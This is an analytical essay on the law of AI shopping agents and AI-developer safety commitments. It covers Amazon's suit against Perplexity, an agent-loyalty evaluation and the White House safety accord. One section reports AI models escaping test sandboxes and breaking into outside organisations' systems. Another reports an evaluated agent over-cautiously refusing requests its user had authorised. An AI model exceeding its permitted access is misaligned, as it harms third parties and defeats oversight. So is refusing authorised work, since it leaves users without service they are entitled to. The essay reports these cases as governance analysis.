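Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns a platform's power to refuse agents altogether. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told its chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. Perplexity went ahead. Its AI agent, the Assistant, did not send Amazon a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software visiting a website and would have let Amazon block the agent.

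Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, the trial judge barred the Assistant from customers' accounts even though the customers had given it access, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

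The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine, but the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for its next step. Amazon argued that Perplexity was therefore directing the Assistant in its store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website.

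On August 4 the appeals court sided with Perplexity and cancelled the order. Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the customer enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that exchanging screenshots and instructions did not by itself mean Perplexity had entered them. Because the Act is mainly a criminal statute, the judges resolved doubts about its meaning against liability. They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

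The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws, based on the evidence so far. They left open whether a company might control its agent closely enough to count as entering the site itself. A case about an agent that logs in from its maker's own servers could therefore have a different result.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court denied Amazon's petition for a rehearing and left the August ruling in place. That is the latest ruling in the case, and no court has yet decided whether Amazon can exclude the Assistant by contract. Smith wrote that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service.

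*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon took up that invitation on September 21 by filing an amended complaint that relied on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, which could matter because the August ruling applied only to the facts then before the judges.

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse users saw a popup with the message "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said it kept such details in secure storage where the agent could use them without seeing them.

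Amazon's contract claim has a weak point because its conditions bind the customers who accepted them, while Perplexity and Meta only supply the software. To win a breach of contract claim against either company, Amazon would have to show that the company had also accepted the conditions, perhaps when an employee opened an account to test the agent. Otherwise, Amazon could argue that the company deliberately induced customers to break their contracts, which is a separate wrong and harder to prove.

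If Amazon can detect an agent, it can block it without winning a lawsuit. Smith wrote that an injunction against Perplexity would "impair consumer choice". A technical block also impairs the choice of people who want to shop with Muse, and the ruling does not prevent it.

Amazon's spokesperson defended the block by arguing that agents should respect a platform's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. The principle is fair, but it applies equally to Amazon's own feature for buying other merchants' goods. Amazon also has its own AI agents, so competition law might limit its power to exclude rivals' agents. The European Law Institute's interim proposal for consumers would have banned such blocks.

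### What the terms cannot take away

Section 10(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (10(2) in the model text) lets a person undo some mistakes made when dealing with another party's software. Suppose a shopper ordering shoes types "11" instead of "1" to a store's chatbot, which places the order without giving the shopper a chance to check it. The shopper can cancel by promptly telling the store and following its reasonable instructions for returning the shoes, unless the shopper has already used or benefited from them. A store can't remove this right in its terms.

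The section is a poor fit for an AI agent's own mistakes. It covers an error made by an individual in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person". If the shopper's own agent orders 12 pairs when asked for one, the shopper made no error, and the faulty software doesn't belong to the store. The store would also argue that it displayed a confirmation page, even though only the agent saw it. A court could stretch the section to help the shopper, but the wording favours the store. The section protects only individuals, so the fan maker whose agent ordered 10,000 motors could not use it.

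Strictly, the section lets the user cancel a purchase when there was no chance to correct an error. It doesn't require anyone to offer that chance, although Greenwood reads it as requiring the agent's provider to confirm purchases with the user. Confirming is still sensible because it prevents many mistakes that the section doesn't cover.

Consumers have more legal protection from unfair terms in Europe than in the United States. Under a 1993 EU directive, a term that a consumer could not negotiate is not binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. X acknowledges in its notice that choosing Irish law does not remove protections that users cannot waive in their home countries. A European user might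 therefore be able to challenge X's clause on autonomous features if a malfunction caused the harm, but would have a much weaker case if the user's own bad instruction caused it.

American courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms but seldom do so in contracts between businesses. FBT Gibbons thinks state laws against unfair business practices are more promising. It points to the game company Epic's lawsuit over Apple's rules for app developers, in which judges found that suppressing truthful information about other ways to pay could be unlawful under California law. A platform that stopped merchants from telling shoppers' agents about lower prices elsewhere might face the same objection. A successful objection would protect shoppers' ability to compare prices, but it wouldn't change who bears the loss from a bad purchase.

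The largest potential liability for providers is fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in another person's interest. Software can't owe this duty, but the company that runs it might. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a customer could ask a court to treat the company as their legal agent. The court would probably look at how the customer set up the software, what the terms provided, and what the company told third parties about its authority. If the court agreed, the company could not secretly take a commission from a shoe shop it recommended.

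Terms that call the parties independent contractors make this argument harder but don't rule it out. Under American agency law, courts look at the actual relationship, whatever the parties call it, and an independent contractor such as an outside lawyer can also be an agent. These disclaimers are therefore risky for providers, because a court that rejected one might impose broader duties than the provider would have accepted in a contract.

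Software companies that serve law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, according to Greenwood, because this helps keep clients' communications protected from disclosure in court. The practice rests on a 1961 appeals court decision, *United States v. Kovel*, which extended that protection to people who help a lawyer give advice. Law firms could not safely use the software without this agreement, so suppliers had to offer it. Consumers have no similar leverage, because a provider loses only one subscription when an individual rejects its terms.

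### Testing a promise of loyalty

Greenwood proposes that providers promise specific, testable duties. For example, a provider might agree not to let a seller's payment influence its recommendations without telling the user. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned the work, which includes a sample contract and a file where the user records spending limits, approved sellers and other preferences.

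The evaluation tests an agent on 47 invented scenarios, 40 for consumers and 7 for businesses. Seven fixed-rule checks test for specific behaviour, such as giving the user a chance to confirm a purchase. A language model then judges whether the whole response met the agent's duties. The April 2026 run tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, instructed to act as a fiduciary. For each check, the table counts only the scenarios to which it applied.

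| Check | Consumer | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a chance to catch errors | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Did not let a seller's payment sway it | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Followed a website's instructions for AI software | 4 of 4 | none applied |
| Put legal requirements ahead of company policy | none applied | 3 of 3 |
| Handled duties to two parties properly | none applied | 1 of 1 |
| Passed the language model's overall judgment | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |

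In some of the failures, the agent was too cautious and refused requests that the user had authorised, citing doubts about its authority that the scenario did not justify. A loyal agent has to carry out the user's instructions as well as stay within them. Refusing a request is usually less harmful than making an unwanted purchase, but a user whose agent refused one in six requests would probably stop using it.

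The perfect scores are limited evidence of reliability. Only two consumer scenarios tested whether a seller's payment would sway the agent, and an agent that gave in half the time would pass both a quarter of the time. An agent that failed a quarter of business tasks would still have about a 13% chance of passing seven in a row. Greenwood warns against reading the pass rates as broad evidence, because the scenarios were hand-picked and nobody has measured how much the language model's judgments vary between runs. The model is also two years old, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

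A bigger limitation is that the test gives the agent loyal instructions and checks whether it follows them. A provider that earns commissions from sellers could instruct its agent to favour them, and the agent could follow those instructions perfectly while users saw only a plausible recommendation. To enforce a promise of loyalty, users would need a contractual right to have someone audit the provider's instructions and its payments from sellers.

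## Voluntary commitments by AI developers

The largest AI companies have promised to let outsiders audit them, although the audits concern safety, not loyalty to users. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the promise at the White House on September 29, 2026. Unlike swap dealers, exporters and card networks, which made their promises to the other party in a deal, the AI companies made theirs to the public, so it is unclear who could hold them to it.

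### One document with two names

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The date, signatures and terms match, so both names refer to the same two-page document. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and Trump told federal agencies to adopt it in a separate order that day.

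The companies agreed to four layers of control over their most capable models, much like the layers large companies use to check their accounts. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors will receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

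The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
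| January 31, 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. Their reports go to the company's board, and publication is not one of the four layers. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so six companies could adopt six different minimums.

In 2023 seven AI developers gave the Biden administration commitments that they meant to keep until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Congress has passed no such regulations. In 2024 the UK and South Korean governments obtained commitments from 16 companies, which promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

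### Who could sue over a broken promise

The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A court would probably not treat the accord as a contract either, because it would ask whether the signatories meant to take on a legal obligation. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which suggests that they didn't. Anyone who wants to enforce a developer's promise to hire an auditor needs another law or contract to attach it to.

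A customer can make a developer's voluntary commitment enforceable by having it repeated in their contract. If a hospital group rents agents under a contract that requires a yearly outside audit, and the developer skips the audit, the hospital group can sue for breach. It may win little, because the missing audit has not yet cost it anything, and a liability cap like the one GitLaw recommends would limit any damages. A right to end the contract and recover prepaid fees would be more useful. Contracts that don't mention audits usually contain an "entire agreement" clause, which excludes promises made elsewhere.

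Even without a contract, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers about something that matters to their choices. The United States has no general privacy statute, so since the late 1990s the FTC has policed websites largely by holding them to the privacy policies they chose to publish. Facebook agreed to an FTC order in one such case in 2012 and paid $5bn in 2019 for breaking it. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects the FTC to treat AI companies' safety statements the same way, now that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

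The December deadlines make such a case easier. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", but it could easily prove that the company had no auditor on January 1. The FTC usually responds to a first deception with an order to stop, and the company faces fines only if it breaks that order. A company can also avoid future cases by promising less.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. He might be among the first to hear that a company had missed one, but to enforce it he would have to sue over an agreement that his administration presents as a success. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with the maker of an AI writing tool that customers could use to write fake reviews, but that objection wouldn't protect a developer that lied about its own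 conduct.

Investors have a stronger remedy if the promise appears in a share prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly registered shares can recover their losses from a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. According to Duball, Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products. Such a warning protects the company from investors who later complain about those claims, but it would not excuse the company for falsely stating that an auditor had reviewed its controls.

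Shareholders can also sue directors who fail to oversee a critical risk. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let such a case proceed in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5m to settle. An AI company that sets up the accord's board committee gives its directors a defence that Boeing's lacked, and also creates a record of what they knew. In both kinds of case, the money goes to shareholders or the company, not to the people the product harmed.

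A government buyer may have the strongest claim, provided its contracts for AI services include the four layers. A developer that knowingly billed a federal agency while falsely certifying that it complied could then owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9m in 2022 after a former security manager brought such a case over its cybersecurity promises. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, but agencies can ask suppliers for audits as part of ordinary purchasing.

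### Agents that escaped from tests

The accord's promise about hacking responds to real incidents. In evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, the prompt told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. Brinsa recounts that three Claude models used the connection to break into the real systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic found the break-ins in late July, after a competitor's disclosure led it to search its own transcripts. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them.

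Anthropic had reported four such cases by the end of September, according to Mascellino, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The news site Nextgov also reported that OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

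These organisations had not hired an agent, sold it anything or accepted anyone's terms, so they have to rely on the general law.

Duball reports that a non-profit group and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer crime law. That law targets people who *knowingly* access a system without permission, so OpenAI can argue that it didn't know what its models were doing. The claimants reply that the models' autonomy is no defence, and another California statute, AB 316, supports them. Since January, it has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But it leaves other defences available, and a court may still want proof that somebody at OpenAI knew what the models were doing.

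Perplexity's victory over Amazon under the same California law may not help OpenAI much. That victory depended on the customer's role in the access, whereas OpenAI itself was running the models that entered Hugging Face, and no customer had sent them there.

A victim could also sue for negligence, and here the accord might help someone who never signed it. A court deciding whether a developer was careless can consider what the industry had agreed to do, but it can also require more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Few tugs had them at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI company could therefore lose even if it had followed the accord exactly, and it would have a hard time justifying a decision to ignore it.

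Under negligence law, courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses between strangers, so an organisation that spent $200,000 checking its servers after a break-in might not recover the money.

### Three states that enforce companies' own promises

Since September 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they test models for severe risks and how they will respond to any they find. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a framework. Companies could once ignore or rewrite their frameworks with little legal risk.

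California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to write, publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500m. The law lists topics the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but mostly lets the company decide what to promise on each. If a company breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

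SB 53 could therefore make the White House accord enforceable, because a company that copies "we will have an independent auditor" into its California framework has a legal duty to follow it. The main weakness of the design is that a company can avoid the duty by leaving the sentence out, and a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. Nevada's card security law doesn't have this problem, since an outside council writes the standard that businesses must meet. SB 53's fines are also small. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1m is 0.2% of a year's sales.

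SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report its agents' break-ins. Large developers must tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm generally has to reach a catastrophic scale, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1bn in damage. An agent that quietly enters three organisations' systems falls well short of that. Anthropic might still have broken its own framework, for example if it had promised to isolate test machines, but the victims could not sue over this because only the attorney general can collect the penalty.

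New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first such requirement in any state. The accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors a year earlier, so for them the Illinois law mainly adds a penalty for stopping the audits.

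Congress could still override state AI rules. Duball notes that it has tried to before, that Trump opposes federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers Congress's earlier proposals "rendered obsolete" by the technology.

### Can competitors agree to be careful?

The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and update their safety standards. Eleven days before the companies signed it, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under competition law, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. If competitors agreed to slow down, subscribers would pay the same fee for a product that improved more slowly.

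The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives don't amount to one. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough even to start such a case. The executives also disagreed in part. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

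An agreement to slow down, even for safety, would carry much more antitrust risk. A professional society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. A promise by six companies not to train models above a certain size would invite the same response. The accord is probably safe as written, because requiring each company to hire an auditor restricts competition very little. Later meetings could go further, however, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the lawyers' job harder by telling reporters that developers were "moving together as one".

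Trump's signature doesn't protect the companies from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies gained no immunity because federal officials had encouraged their scheme. Only Congress, or a procedure it has authorised, can grant an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questions the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking exemptions to agree on development limits.

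The requests for regulation and for an exemption are consistent, however. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, and banks had a similar fear of being the only ones bound by the Resolution Stay Protocol. Regulation would solve this by binding every developer, and an exemption would let developers bind themselves in the meantime. Ferguson's suspicion is more useful as a reason to keep any exemption narrow. The exemption could cover shared tests and incident reports, with a government observer present, and exclude prices and release dates.

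### Private governance and public infrastructure

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves questions open. The best argument for this approach is that the companies know their models and can change a testing rule in a week, while Congress has not agreed on any rule. The companies also have some reason to watch each other. In July, one company's disclosure led Anthropic to conduct a search that no law required, and it found break-ins that the victims had missed.

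American nuclear power is the strongest precedent. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced operators to inspect every plant and grades the results confidentially. Each utility knew that another's accident could close its own reactors, so they accepted criticism from their peers that they might have fought from the government. But a public regulator backed the institute with the power to shut plants down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had been asleep on duty. The AI accord also has inspections, but no regulator with that power backs it.

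Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that debates about AI focus too much on which rules to impose, and that governments also have to build the institutions that produce and apply rules. She proposes three such institutions. Developers would register their most powerful models with the government. AI agents would have registered identities, so that anyone dealing with one could find out who was responsible for it. Governments would also create "regulatory markets", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

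In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents. Private regulators then compete to offer ways of achieving it, and the government licenses those whose methods work. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

This keeps the speed and expertise that defenders of the accord value, but adds public oversight of the inspectors. Under the accord, a company picks and pays its own auditor, and nobody checks the auditor's work. Credit rating agencies worked on similar terms before 2008, when the banks that packaged mortgages paid for their ratings, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Hadfield's private regulators would also be tempted to be lenient, but a public body could take away their business if they were.

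Her scheme depends on the government being able to measure results. That is feasible for mistaken purchases or break-ins, which happen often enough to count. It is much harder for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, because careless and careful regulators would both report zero disasters. For those risks the government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require its own experts.

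The agent registry would have done little for the organisations that Claude entered, since an agent that breaks in doesn't present its registration. Registering the models could help more if it came with a duty to report break-ins below SB 53's catastrophic threshold.

Neither the accord nor Hadfield's plan funds those organisations, so they would still need the courts. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing AI's harms takes both legal liability and regulation, which seems right. Legislators could start by licensing auditors, whom Illinois needs by 2028. A state licence that auditors could lose for careless work would cost developers almost nothing.
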